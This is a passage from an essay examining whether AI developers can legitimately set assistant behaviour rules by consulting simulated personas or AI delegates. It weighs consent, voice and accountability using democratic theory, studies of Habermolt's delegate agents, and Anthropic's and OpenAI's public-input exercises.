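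Inclusion means sharing power with participants. Agnew and colleagues take the idea from Sherry Arnstein, who wrote in 1969 that participation in planning should redistribute power to people who lack it. Even people who only supply data can withhold it, drop out, complain, or report problems to a regulator or a newspaper. Replacing them with a model removes these options, however well the model predicts their answers. Agnew and colleagues find this especially troubling when the simulated groups are ones that research has long excluded, because more diverse data is then offered as the remedy for exclusion while the people themselves remain excluded.

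Agnew and colleagues' argument also applies to much human participation. They point out that people can be present in a process without influencing it. An annotator who applies the designers' preferences, as in Coyne's extension model, has very little voice to lose. Agnew and colleagues also allow that some participants may want to give up their role, and say that a truly inclusive process would ask them whether they do. They could accept substitutes in projects where participants set the agenda and then check whether the substitutes present their concerns properly. Such substitutes would be more like AI delegates than personas.

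### Losing the habit

Later work describes a further harm, which builds up over time. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) compare the skills that deliberation requires to muscles, which weaken without exercise. The paper, written for DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, lists seven such skills, including examining one's own values, listening, tolerating conflict and moving from private opinions to a shared judgment.

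Chwalisz and colleagues take their test for a technology from David Krakauer, who distinguishes tools that build an ability from tools that replace it. An abacus is complementary because people who train on one are better at arithmetic even without it. A tool is competitive if the ability declines once the tool is gone. Chwalisz and colleagues place simulated publics at the competitive extreme, because the simulated people "learn" nothing and the real ones get no practice. An agent that deliberates for a particular person has the same defect, and they think it stops that person from practicing all seven skills at once.

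They don't oppose automation in general. Transcription and translation tools take away almost none of the participants' practice. A machine-drafted summary takes away some, but may be worthwhile if the participants then question and revise it. Handing over the work of making sense of a discussion, or of facing another person's experience, defeats the purpose of the process. They leave one hard case open, in which a tool produces a measurably better recommendation that participants understand but couldn't have reached themselves.

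Chwalisz and colleagues say that few of these tools have been tested empirically in this way, so they mostly reason about the likely direction of a tool's effect. The size of the effect is also uncertain. They count more than 1,000 deliberative assemblies worldwide. If each had 100 members, only about 100,000 people would ever have exercised their skills in one. The argument is strong where a simulation replaces a discussion that real people would otherwise have held, but weak against the developer in the running case, whose alternative was a staff meeting. The larger risk is that companies and governments get used to simulating and stop building ways to bring people together.

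Other AI researchers make the same distinction. *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, recommends using AI to help people deliberate. One of its four principles is that AI should supplement active citizenship, not replace it.

### What experiments on voice measure

Psychologists have tested whether people care about being heard even when it can't affect the result. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set 179 undergraduates a goal for a task. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter fixed the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke afterwards judged it fairer than those who never spoke. Students'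 sense of control over the goal explained only part of the difference.

An opinion given after the decision can't have influenced it, so the students apparently valued something besides influence, most plausibly recognition. But the same result shows how easily a decision-maker can make people feel that a process is fair. The developer could adopt its rule, invite comments afterward, and expect to look fairer than if it had invited none.

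*Action or opportunity*, a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, tested the effect of having a chance to speak separately from the effect of speaking. Having the chance predicted how fair the students found the procedure, but using it did not. This fits the procedural legitimacy objection well, since a simulation produces words for stakeholders without giving them a chance to speak. Both experiments used students and small stakes, and most research on voice comes from Western countries. People elsewhere may mind less about not being heard.

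Most experiments on AI in deliberation have been about AI that assists real people. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, ran a survey experiment with a representative sample of 1,850 people in Germany. They told some respondents that AI would carry out supporting tasks in a deliberation, and told others that humans would. The AI group was less willing to take part and expected a worse deliberation. This penalty was larger among people who saw AI as risky and smaller among people who saw benefits in it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new divide, in which people who distrust AI withdraw from processes that use it. This would be a particular problem for a developer using such a process to decide how AI behaves, because the people most worried about AI would be the first to stay away.

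Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also acknowledge a conflicting result. In a 2024 study by Tessler and colleagues, people who had used an AI mediator were more satisfied with it than with human mediators. Experience may therefore reduce the penalty, but Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that most people invited to take part will have no such experience.

Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich went further in a 2020 experiment by testing AI as a decision-maker. They asked 572 people to judge European Union decisions made by politicians, by an AI system or by both together. Respondents tended to see the AI system as illegitimate when it decided alone. They rated the process and results of joint decisions about as highly as those of politicians alone, but thought politicians alone were more open to citizens. None of these experiments tested simulated citizens, so predicting how the public would react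 to a rule chosen by personas requires extrapolating from them.

All of them measure perceived legitimacy, so a high score wouldn't show that the developer had a right to decide. The findings are somewhat relevant to recognition, because whether an act shows respect depends partly on how people understand it. If everyone came to regard an accurate prediction as a polite way of being consulted, the sister in the funeral example might have no complaint. Manin's argument doesn't depend on attitudes in this way, because the discussion it calls for is still missing when people are content to go without it.

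### People whom nobody would have heard

A defender can answer that hardly anyone gets the hearing that simulation is being compared with, and that simulation takes nothing from Maria if nobody was ever going to hear her. AI companies don't consult most of the people their products affect, and even a real mini-public seats only a tiny part of the population.

Real panels may also fall short for a deeper reason. The political theorist Böker contends that mini-publics can't provide the legitimacy deliberative democrats want from them. In Böker's view, citizens must actively claim justification from those in authority, and a mini-public's usefulness to the authorities sidelines or undermines this. If so, a developer that convened 100 real people to advise on its rule would still not have met the standard.

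If a developer would otherwise have consulted nobody, running a simulation does Maria no additional wrong, as the reply says, but it doesn't give her a voice either. Böker's criticism also counts more heavily against simulation than against a company's panel. Panel members can at least reject the question, walk out or hold a press conference, whereas a persona has no standing to claim anything from anyone.

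A developer could also publish the draft rule and take comments before deciding, which would give far more people an opportunity to comment than it could seat in a room. Very few people would write, but everyone who found out about the draft would have the chance, and the experiment with 100 students suggests that people care about having it. A model could help read and summarize the comments. Lazar and Manuali think this use is compatible with democratic values, and may help to realize them, if the summaries are accurate. They warn that models tend to report what many people said and miss the rare comment that matters, such as a minority's account of how a policy would harm it. A summary could easily miss Maria's comment about her daughter, so somebody at the company would have to check what was left out.

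### Simulation as rehearsal

Another reply is that simulated discussion can't replace a real one but can improve it. Before a mini-public meets, its organizers could run the discussion with personas and look for arguments missing from the briefing papers. If a persona raised the question of children, the organizers could find a parent to speak about it. During the meeting, a model could point out a perspective the group had passed over, or a strong objection it hadn't dealt with as it moved toward consensus. Chwalisz and colleagues count both as complementary uses.

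Rehearsal can also train the people who run these meetings. A new facilitator could practise on a simulated group that argues, interrupts and drifts off the subject, then return to the same point and try a different intervention. If the trainee handles a quarrel badly, no real participant loses the chance to be heard. Research suggests that people treat chatbots more callously than they treat one another, so an experienced facilitator would still have to explain what a real group would have done differently.

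Participants can prepare with a model too. Chwalisz and colleagues describe Cartographer, a tool by the company Plural Reality that assemblies in Japan have used. After an expert has spoken and answered questions, each member works alone with the tool to set out what they think and what they don't yet understand. The members at each table then look at everyone's notes on a shared screen before discussion starts. The tool prompts members with questions and doesn't supply a position, and the shared screen makes it harder for the most confident members to dominate.

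This reply mostly succeeds, because in all these uses a real person hears the argument and can take it up or reject it. On Manin's account, opposing arguments are valuable for this reason, and it doesn't matter much whether a person or a model came up with them. The evidence is limited, since many of these uses are proposals or early trials that nobody has compared with ordinary preparation.

Rehearsing with simulated stakeholders can also start to replace hearing from real ones. An organizer who has a fluent persona of a single mother may not bother to find a single mother. Chwalisz and colleagues list this among the competitive uses, where simulated stakeholders take the place of people testifying about their own lives. Even if the persona made the same points a real single mother would, the group would no longer have to answer someone who could tell them they had misunderstood her.

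### Hearings that change nothing

A more cynical reply is that voice has little value when the decider ignores it. Companies and governments often consult people after deciding. If Maria spends an evening writing a letter and the developer files it unread, she is hardly better off than if the developer had filed a prediction of it.

The reply is a good criticism of sham consultation. Voice includes having one's case considered, so a letter that nobody reads does not give its writer a voice. The students who spoke after the goal was fixed felt better treated than those who stayed silent, but it would be odd to conclude that they had a say in the goal. Research on fairness has also found that offering people a voice can backfire when they come to suspect that the offer is a sham.

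But simulated hearings aren't valuable just because some real ones are worthless. Instead, a developer should ask people only while it is still willing to change the rule, and should tell them plainly when it is unwilling. It can also consider a case without agreeing with it. The developer might read Maria's letter, discuss an exception for children and decide against it for reasons it could defend. Maria would still have had a voice, even though she lost, as people who take part in politics usually do.

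## Testing for accountability

Consent and voice matter before a decision, while accountability matters mostly afterwards, when the rule is in force and somebody wants an explanation. Suppose a man asks the assistant to improve a letter to his sister, who is considering an abortion. The letter threatens to tell their parents unless she does what he wants. Nobody at the company thought to write an exception for threats into the developer's rule, so the assistant volunteers no moral view. It corrects the grammar and makes the threat more persuasive. When the sister finds out how her brother wrote the letter, she wants to know who decided that the assistant should keep quiet.

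### Resembling people and answering to them

The company could tell her that it represented people like her, since some of the 10,000 personas were women of her age and region. Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) explains why this is a weak answer. Pitkin starts from the idea that to represent people is to make them present again, then separates different views of representation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out. One view focuses on authorisation, meaning how a representative got the position, for instance by winning an election. Another focuses on accountability, meaning whether the people represented can punish the representative or get a response. A third, descriptive representation, focuses on how accurately the representative resembles the people represented.

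Personas can resemble a population, but its members did not appoint them and cannot remove them or make them explain themselves. Pitkin held that descriptive representation leaves "no room for representation as accountability". A portrait, for example, can be a good or bad likeness, but it has no obligations to the sitter.

Pitkin describes two further views. Symbolic representation depends on whether the people represented accept the symbol, and the public has never heard of these personas. Substantive representation means acting in people's interest and in a way that responds to them. This suits a defender of simulation better, because Pitkin says a representative needn't literally act on people's wishes as long as those wishes are "potentially relevant". A perfect simulation would register any change in them as soon as staff ran it again. But the personas only return answers, which staff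 count, and then the developer acts. If anyone represents the sister in this sense, it is the developer, and the personas are a source it consulted. (Jarrett and colleagues' equal-payoff condition likewise tests where a stand-in leads, not who can dismiss it.)

The developer did treat the personas as speaking for the public. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wendy Salkin argues that an audience can turn someone into an informal representative by taking their statements as the group's own or relying on them to learn what the group wants. Salkin calls this audience conferral and says it isn't a form of authorisation. It explains how the personas came to influence the developer, but it doesn't show that anybody gave them the right to do so.

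Resemblance still matters in politics. Anne Phillips gives four reasons for wanting representatives who resemble the people they represent: they serve as role models, partly make up for past exclusion, raise interests that others overlook, and draw more people into democratic life. Only the argument about overlooked interests applies to personas. A persona might mention something the staff had missed, but girls will not see it as a role model, and adding it to a script does not make up for past exclusion.

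A critic could object that members of a mini-public are in much the same position, since they too resemble the public and voters can't remove them. Some theorists answer that a lottery is itself a way of authorising people. Members can also explain themselves, which is one of two meanings Jane Mansbridge finds in the word "accountability". The other is being punished for doing wrong. Mansbridge thinks political theorists have relied too much on punishment. If people can pick a representative who already shares their goals, they have less need to threaten that person, and accountability can mostly consist of discussing reasons.

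On representation, Pitkin's subject, the best argument for simulation may be that a perfect digital twin of Maria would have exactly her preferences. On Mansbridge's view, Maria would then have little reason to threaten it. But Maria didn't pick the twin, and Mansbridge still requires representatives to give reasons, partly so that both sides can find out whether they still agree. A model can produce reasons on request, but they would be the reasons Maria might give for her own opinion, and the sister wants the reasons of whoever adopted the rule.

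### Who answers for the letter

At least four parties contributed to the rule, and each can blame another. The modeller who built the personas was supposed to estimate opinion, and nobody asked for opinions about threats. The supplier of the language model sold a general-purpose product and never heard of the rule. The team that commissioned the panel passed on a percentage and left the decision to others. The executive who adopted the rule followed what looked like a clear public preference.

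Steven Luo, Saanvi Arora and Carlos Guirado describe the same pattern in government in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*. The model's developer, the party that commissioned the simulation and the policymaker blame one another, and responsibility for the decision ends up with "technology". Luo, Arora and Guirado suspect that this is partly why simulations appeal to politicians.

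All four excuses in the running case may be true, but people are still accountable for the rule. The executive is accountable for adopting it, because an estimate can't adopt a rule and the executive could have rejected it or asked what it would do in bad cases. The others are accountable for less: the team for the question and for treating 62% as enough, the modeller for any claim about accuracy, and the supplier for what it said the model was fit for.

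The sister can't see any of this. Luo and colleagues point out that US law offers some remedies when a policy disproportionately harms protected groups, but a claimant needs a traceable decision by an identifiable actor. By the time a simulation's results reach a legislature or an agency, the choices that shaped them, such as which outcomes to measure, are largely invisible. Some of these remedies are even harder to use against a private company's rule, because the constitutional guarantee of equal protection binds only governments.

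An executive can also use an ordinary opinion poll to avoid responsibility for a decision. But a poll's respondents are real people, so if the company misreported the question, 10,000 people could say what it had really asked them.

The developer is subject to some control even though nobody elects it. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, list seven ways of holding unelected international bodies to account, and most have a counterpart here. Superiors can dismiss the executive, investors can withhold money, regulators can supervise, courts can impose penalties, rival firms can criticize, customers can leave, and publicity can damage the company's name. Of these, the sister could perhaps use the courts and the newspapers.

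None of these controls works through the personas, and a very accurate simulation could weaken some of them. Fear of a public reaction, for example, restrains a company partly because it can't be sure what the reaction will be. A developer with a perfect simulation could find out which groups would protest against a rule, and then write its rules so that only groups that wouldn't protest lose. Luo and colleagues similarly warn that the same model of an immigrant population could help one government improve its services and another plan deportations.

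### Three preconditions

In their paper for a workshop on policy simulation in April 2026, Luo, Arora and Guirado propose three conditions that a simulation should meet before it informs a consequential decision.

1. Do not treat simulations of marginalized populations as neutral technical outputs. The historical data behind such a simulation partly reflects discriminatory policy, so it can't serve as an independent check. Once the results are in an official record, later models may also use them as a baseline. The modellers should therefore generate calibration data together with the communities, test the model against what those communities report, and disclose which differences within them it can't capture. Where they can't do this, they should leave the group out of the simulation and say so prominently.
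2. Do not simulate populations without their participation. People should help choose the scenarios, the outcomes and the assumptions about behavior before anyone builds the model. They should also help validate it, and get the results in plain language while they can still contest the interpretation. Asking them to comment on a finished simulation isn't enough.
3. Do not simulate without accountability. This has three parts. The record has to attribute every important choice to an identified party. Whoever commissions the simulation must not control its validation. And the people affected need a formal way to contest both the simulation and its use.

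The third condition would have changed a good deal in the running case. The record would show who chose a yes-or-no question, who decided that 62% was enough, and who checked the personas. An outsider would have tested the personas, and the sister would know where to send the letter.

Luo and colleagues also ask simulation developers to publish reports on how they built and validated each simulation, whom they consulted, and who is qualified to interpret the results. Developers would keep these reports up to date and include failures that occur in use. A journalist could use such a report even if the sister couldn't.

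If the simulation is perfect, as this argument assumes, independent validation is nearly a formality, though somebody outside the company would still have to establish that it was perfect. Legible decisions and recourse are as necessary as before. The warning about marginalized groups also still partly applies, because people who expect companies to ignore them may settle for very little, and a simulation that correctly predicts their resigned "yes" would record it as approval.

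The participation condition is the most expensive to meet. If a community has to help design the scenarios and check the results, the developer could ask its members about the rule at the same meetings, so simulation would save much less. The condition may still be right, but it suggests that simulation would be worthwhile mainly where one round of participation can support many later questions.

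Luo and colleagues argue for these conditions but don't test whether meeting them makes institutions more accountable. No one is yet required to meet them, and Luo and colleagues hope that voluntary guidelines will work because the research community is small and governments adopt such tools slowly. These reasons are less reassuring in the case of AI companies, which already have the models and don't need a legislature's permission to consult personas.

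### A delegate that its owner can correct

The sister might have fared better if each simulated person had belonged to someone, as an AI delegate belongs to the person who sets it up and can correct it. Using delegates is the strongest of the replies that redesign the process, because it is meant to make taking part easier without disputing its value.

Its supporters note that people miss many decisions. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that agents which know their users' preferences could attend public consultations for them, and that law would then reflect people's interests more closely than occasional elections allow, but it does not recommend that agents fully replace people. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes a theoretical study of participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Artificial delegates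 learned how participants voted and stood in for those who were absent, and the results matched those of a full turnout. That finding concerns accuracy, and the objection applies even to accurate simulations. Whether a delegate can also restore accountability depends on what its owner can do with it.

The most detailed evidence comes from *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), a report on a public website of the same name where people's agents deliberate for them.

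1. Interview. The user chats with an agent, which tries to learn her values. Its instructions tell it to keep the conversation casual and ask one question at a time.
2. Memory. The agent writes what it considers worth keeping into a text document, and draws on that document in every later deliberation.
3. Opinion. At intervals the user has chosen, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that it knows enough about her. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences without asking her. She can also send it to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews her about the topic.
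4. Statements and ranking. Any agent may propose a statement for the whole group to agree on. Every agent ranks all the proposals, and the Schulze method, a voting rule, picks a winner.
5. Revision. The user can edit the memory, the opinion, the ranking or any statement her agent wrote. She can also withdraw the opinion. The website then recalculates the result.
6. Weekly email. A language model compares the agent's recent actions with the memory and estimates which is most likely to misrepresent the user. The email puts that action at the top, with a link for correcting it.

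If the agent misunderstood Maria in the interview, the email won't reveal the mistake, because the memory used for the comparison contains it too.

The Schulze method compares options in pairs. Suppose nine agents rank three statements about the developer's rule: keep it as drafted (A), add an exception for children (B), or let each user choose (C). Four agents rank them A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so each statement loses to another. The method therefore compares chains of wins, where a chain's strength is the number of agents on the winning side of its narrowest win. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 5. A's direct win over B also has a strength of 6, while the chain from B through C to A has a strength of 5. A therefore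 wins, although five of the nine agents prefer C to A.

New statements can arrive after an agent has finished ranking. Until the agents run again, the website puts each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking, so part of Maria's ranking comes from the website rather than from Maria or her agent.

### What users did with it

When Low and colleagues wrote their report, the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. They measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means practically the same meaning. Opinions that agents wrote autonomously averaged 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just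 as similar, at 0.747.

Similar opinions aren't necessarily wrong, and only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the gap could partly reflect who agreed to an interview. But Low and colleagues think the gap suggests that the model's default view was replacing the agent's information about its user. Agents with more text about their users wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's.

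The winning statements tended to be vague. Low and colleagues compared the site's method with nine others on ten deliberations, using two language models as judges. The site's method produced the statements that agents were most likely to recognize as their own. But on a five-point scale of how ready a statement was to put into practice, it scored only 2.2 from one judge and 1.5 from the other. A statement at level 2 names a kind of action but doesn't identify who must take it or how anyone would enforce it, so a developer that promised to obey it would be promising very little.

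Revision matters most for accountability, but only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site had ever revised one. Most corrections were saved to the agent's memory, so they affected what it wrote later. But they didn't change opinions it had already given in similar deliberations, and the user would have to find and fix each of those herself. Low and colleagues observe that this problem gets worse the more an agent does for its user. The site also couldn't distinguish a corrected mistake from a change of mind.

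The few corrections that users explained in writing show what the others may have missed. Some users toned down claims that were stronger than their own views, for instance by changing "essential" to "supporting". Others added a consideration the agent had left out, and one complained, "I don't even know what this is saying." One user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point in a new draft but kept its original conclusion in favor of world government, and the user gave up. About half of these exchanges followed an email about opinions the team had flagged as risky, so they don't show how often agents get people wrong.

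The many people who did not revise may have been satisfied, or they may not have looked. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (July 2026), Low and Duys offered the simpler explanation that nobody checks an agent when the result of the deliberation changes nothing. If they are right, people would return to check their agents when a decision had real consequences.

Evidence from other settings makes that doubtful. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) reports that the investment company Vanguard let some small investors choose a policy for how it voted their shares, and only 2% of those eligible signed up. These investors had money at stake, although signing up for a scheme isn't quite the same as correcting a delegate. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, cites experiments on liquid democracy, in which people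 can pass their votes to others, who may pass them on again. Participants delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and the groups did worse than they would have with simple majority voting.

A power can work without much use, as a defender might point out, when the people subject to it foresee punishment and want to avoid it. Officials in many places know that voters could recall them between elections, even though voters almost never do. There is no sign that Habermolt's agents wrote more carefully because a user might read the result. The right to correct such an agent improves its work only when someone uses it, unless the possibility of complaints worries the company that built the agent.

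### How much a delegate gives back

By setting up a delegate, Maria provides part of what the personas lacked. In Pitkin's terms, the delegate has authorisation as well as resemblance. The scope of that authorisation may be unclear, however. Maria might tell the delegate about her daughter and about school policy, then find that it has taken a position on abortion. Low and Duys themselves accept that learning what someone would prefer is far from having a mandate to act for her.

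Maria would also have to say what kind of representative she wants. Political theorists distinguish delegates, who follow the preferences of the people they represent, from trustees, who follow their own judgment of what is best. Fulay and colleagues suggest that AI representatives could eventually vote as an investor would with more time and knowledge. Such a representative would be closer to a trustee, and permission to repeat Maria's views wouldn't cover improving on them. In either role, the representative's vote wouldn't amount to Maria's consent to the rule.

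The interview restores voice to a smaller extent. Maria can mention her daughter without being asked, which no persona allowed her to do. But the interviewer's wording can change what she says. In Low and Duys's example, a parent leans towards banning social media for under-15s after a question about children's mental health online, but the same parent leans against a ban after a question about whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. Maria might not notice the effect, since both answers would sound like her own.

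After that, mostly other agents read what she said. Low and colleagues concede that agents now do most of the deliberating that is supposed to change people, and that it is an open question whether a user who reads the winning statement benefits at all. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, would give AI a smaller role. They would let it prompt people to reflect, summarize thousands of comments and keep a discussion civil, because none of this requires it to reach a judgment for a participant. They also expect each additional participant to add little cost. That would weaken the case for delegates, but it saves only the organizers' labor, and people like Maria would still have to find time to take part.

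A delegate provides the most accountability, at least within its own small domain. Maria can see what it said in her name, ask for a new draft and withdraw her opinion. Few voters have as much control over a member of parliament. If she never uses these powers, the delegate is hard to distinguish from a digital twin that somebody made with her permission.

Low and Duys think that an agent nobody corrects may come to reflect the company that built its underlying model, and that everyone whose agent uses that model may start to sound the same. Habermolt's agents ran on a model from Google. This is a quality problem for most subjects, but in value-setting it is also a conflict of interest, because the developer might be consulting thousands of delegates that run on its own model and hearing its own defaults from most of them.

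### Control over the developer

Suppose Maria reads every email and corrects every mistake her delegate makes, and the group's final statement asks for an exception for children. The developer can still keep its rule. It chose the question and decided whose agents could join, and it can close the website next year. Maria controls only what her delegate says about the rule. The rule stays in place even if she withdraws an opinion that the developer has already acted on.

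Shareholders are in a stronger position, which is why Fulay and colleagues think they would make a good trial for AI representatives. Shares carry votes, but a fund manager usually casts them for all the fund's investors, often knowing little about what they want. Under the proposal, a model estimates how likely each investor is to support a motion, and the fund weights the estimates by the size of each investment. An investor who owns 2% of the fund, and whose model gives a 70% chance of support, adds 1.4 percentage points to the total. The fund would still decide whether to split its votes in proportion or give them all to the majority, but the representatives would help people use a power that already exists. An AI assistant's users have no such votes, and the sister isn't even a user.

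In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) argue that participation without such power leaves the relationship between developer and participants unchanged. They rely on the idea of domination, which means being subject to someone else's arbitrary will. A benevolent dictator's subjects may be treated well, but they have no guarantee that this will last. The same is true, in a milder way, of participants when a developer invites them as it likes and decides which of their suggestions count. Maas and Moreno Inglés say that this kind of participation lacks "teeth" and that participants can rarely say no to building the system at all.

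Johannes Himmelreich argues against such proposals on the grounds that participation takes considerable resources and AI seldom has the coercive or pervasive effects that would justify them. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that nobody in a modern society can opt out of AI altogether, because medicine, finance and the courts all depend on it. Their reply is reasonable for AI as a whole, but less so for a single assistant that people can easily replace.

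Maas and Moreno Inglés propose mostly legal remedies. They note that the European Union's AI Act mentions involving stakeholders "when relevant", which leaves the choice to companies. They don't think a law could name the right groups in advance, since these differ between a hospital and a chatbot. They would instead require the design process to include an independent party trained in deciding whom to involve. The developer would have to disclose what participants said and what it did in response. Participants could contest this account, and someone independent would check it. Maas and Moreno Inglés also recommend exploring cooperatives and other forms of ownership that would give the people affected some control, though they admit that nobody has a clear plan for doing this at the scale of the largest companies.

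These measures would give the developer a duty it couldn't drop when it became inconvenient, which neither personas nor delegates can do. But unless ownership is shared, the independent party can only make the developer consider what people said, and the developer still makes the rule. Much would also depend on who appoints and pays that party.

The sister needs somewhat different help than Maria does. She had no delegate, and she could hardly have known beforehand that a rule about moral opinions would affect her. Even without having taken part in anything, she could use a right to complain afterward to someone who can see the record and order the developer to reconsider the rule.

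## Comparing the process with its real alternatives

The developer consulted simulated personas, so it had no real person's consent and the sister had no one to write to. A defender of simulation can accept this and ask what the developer should have done instead. A few AI companies have asked real people how their systems should behave, but the defender can argue that those consultations fail the same tests and cost much more.

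### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the American public in 2023 to help pick the rules for a chatbot. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, though its tools couldn't track race. The organizers invited only people with some familiarity with generative AI, because pilot runs without this filter had produced confused and off-topic statements.

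Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organizers told them that the results would become rules for training a chatbot. The organizers also supplied 21 example statements, seven of them inspired by the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written for its assistant, Claude. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

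After that, the organizers had a lot to decide. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were duplicates, hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275. It dropped "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no way of reporting anything. To choose among the rest, the organizers used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and a statement's score was the product of the two levels of agreement:

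score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the public constitution. The score is the product of the two groups' agreement rates. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller group agree with a statement. The larger group made up about 65% of participants, so roughly 72% of everyone agrees, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285. Even a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72 and narrowly fails.

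*Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule, but a plain majority falls well short of this threshold. If 62% of each group had supported the developer's rule about moral views, the rule would have scored 0.38 and the opposite rule even lower, so the public constitution would have contained neither. In the real process, a statement putting the common good first and another putting individual liberty first both dropped out for lack of consensus. The method protects a minority from principles it dislikes, but it leaves the most contested questions for somebody else to decide.

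The organizers based the threshold on Anthropic's constitution, in which they counted 95 distinct ideas. They took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, partly because they knew that training worked with a constitution of that size. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no true reference point for the threshold. The organizers also merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction to "choose the response that" has some quality.

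Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, which shared about half their concepts. The public constitution put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and the model trained on it showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a test of social stereotypes. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own 2023 account, describes the difference as clear but small. Both models were for research, and the public constitution did not replace Claude's, but Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from the project when it trained its Claude 3 models.

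### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey about the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt OpenAI had selected and explained their rankings, but they didn't read the Spec. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses by applying the Spec, and participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

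OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into amendments. In the automated version, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec and checked whether they brought the rankings closer to people's own. In the other version, a researcher proposed the changes, and a model judged whether participants' written explanations supported them. That last step is a small case of simulated stakeholder input, because a model estimated what people would endorse without anyone asking them. OpenAI acknowledges that only going back to people could establish the ground truth, and that it did not check its final proposals with participants.

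OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and setting others aside "based on principle or feasibility". The reviewers had reasons that participants couldn't have seen from single prompts, such as the risk of large-scale, targeted political persuasion. OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes at higher levels of the Spec's hierarchy of instructions. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules that developers and users can't override.

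### Who sets the values in late 2026

Neither company has since given the public a binding role. Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, and the company's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says the document's content directly shapes Claude's behavior. Anthropic consulted widely by industry standards. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that more than a dozen outsiders reviewed the document, including a California judge and a Vatican official, and Mint's *Why Anthropic Is Asking Religious Leaders About AI Consciousness* reports that the company spent months talking to religious scholars and philosophers.

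Anthropic chose the people who worked on Claude's constitution. The political theorist Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, objects that a small internal team wrote it with help from a few experts and Claude itself, while the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude had no part in it. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic describes the document as the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. This gives the document authority over training and other guidance, but Anthropic can still rewrite it. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is too early to make amendments difficult, since the text is at best a second draft. That is sensible, but the constitution can't bind Anthropic while the company can amend it at will.

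OpenAI's arrangement is similar. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that staff from many departments approve the final text. Public feedback is one regular input, alongside internal testing, changes in safety policy and new products. In October 2026 the company reorganized the Spec around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own description, the company writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, and developers and users direct the models within them. In November, thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* noted that the Spec remains the only source of instructions at the highest level of authority.

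### The same three tests

Participants in both exercises consented to take part, but hardly any consented to anything more. Anthropic's participants at least knew that their votes would help make rules for a chatbot, but they voted on separate statements and never on the finished constitution. Even someone who liked every principle in it hadn't agreed to what a model should do when two of them conflict, which Huang and colleagues left to the model. OpenAI's participants never saw the amendments. This is not a serious failure for the companies, because few of an assistant's rules need anybody's consent.

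Real input gives people more of a voice than simulated input does. On Polis, which Anthropic used, Maria could have written that the AI should not discuss abortion with children, and other participants could have voted on her statement if the moderators let it through. She would have had less freedom in OpenAI's survey, where she could have explained her worry only if somebody had picked a prompt that made it relevant. But OpenAI's participants had a better chance of changing a product, because OpenAI was deciding how to amend the real Spec, while Anthropic was running an experiment on research models.

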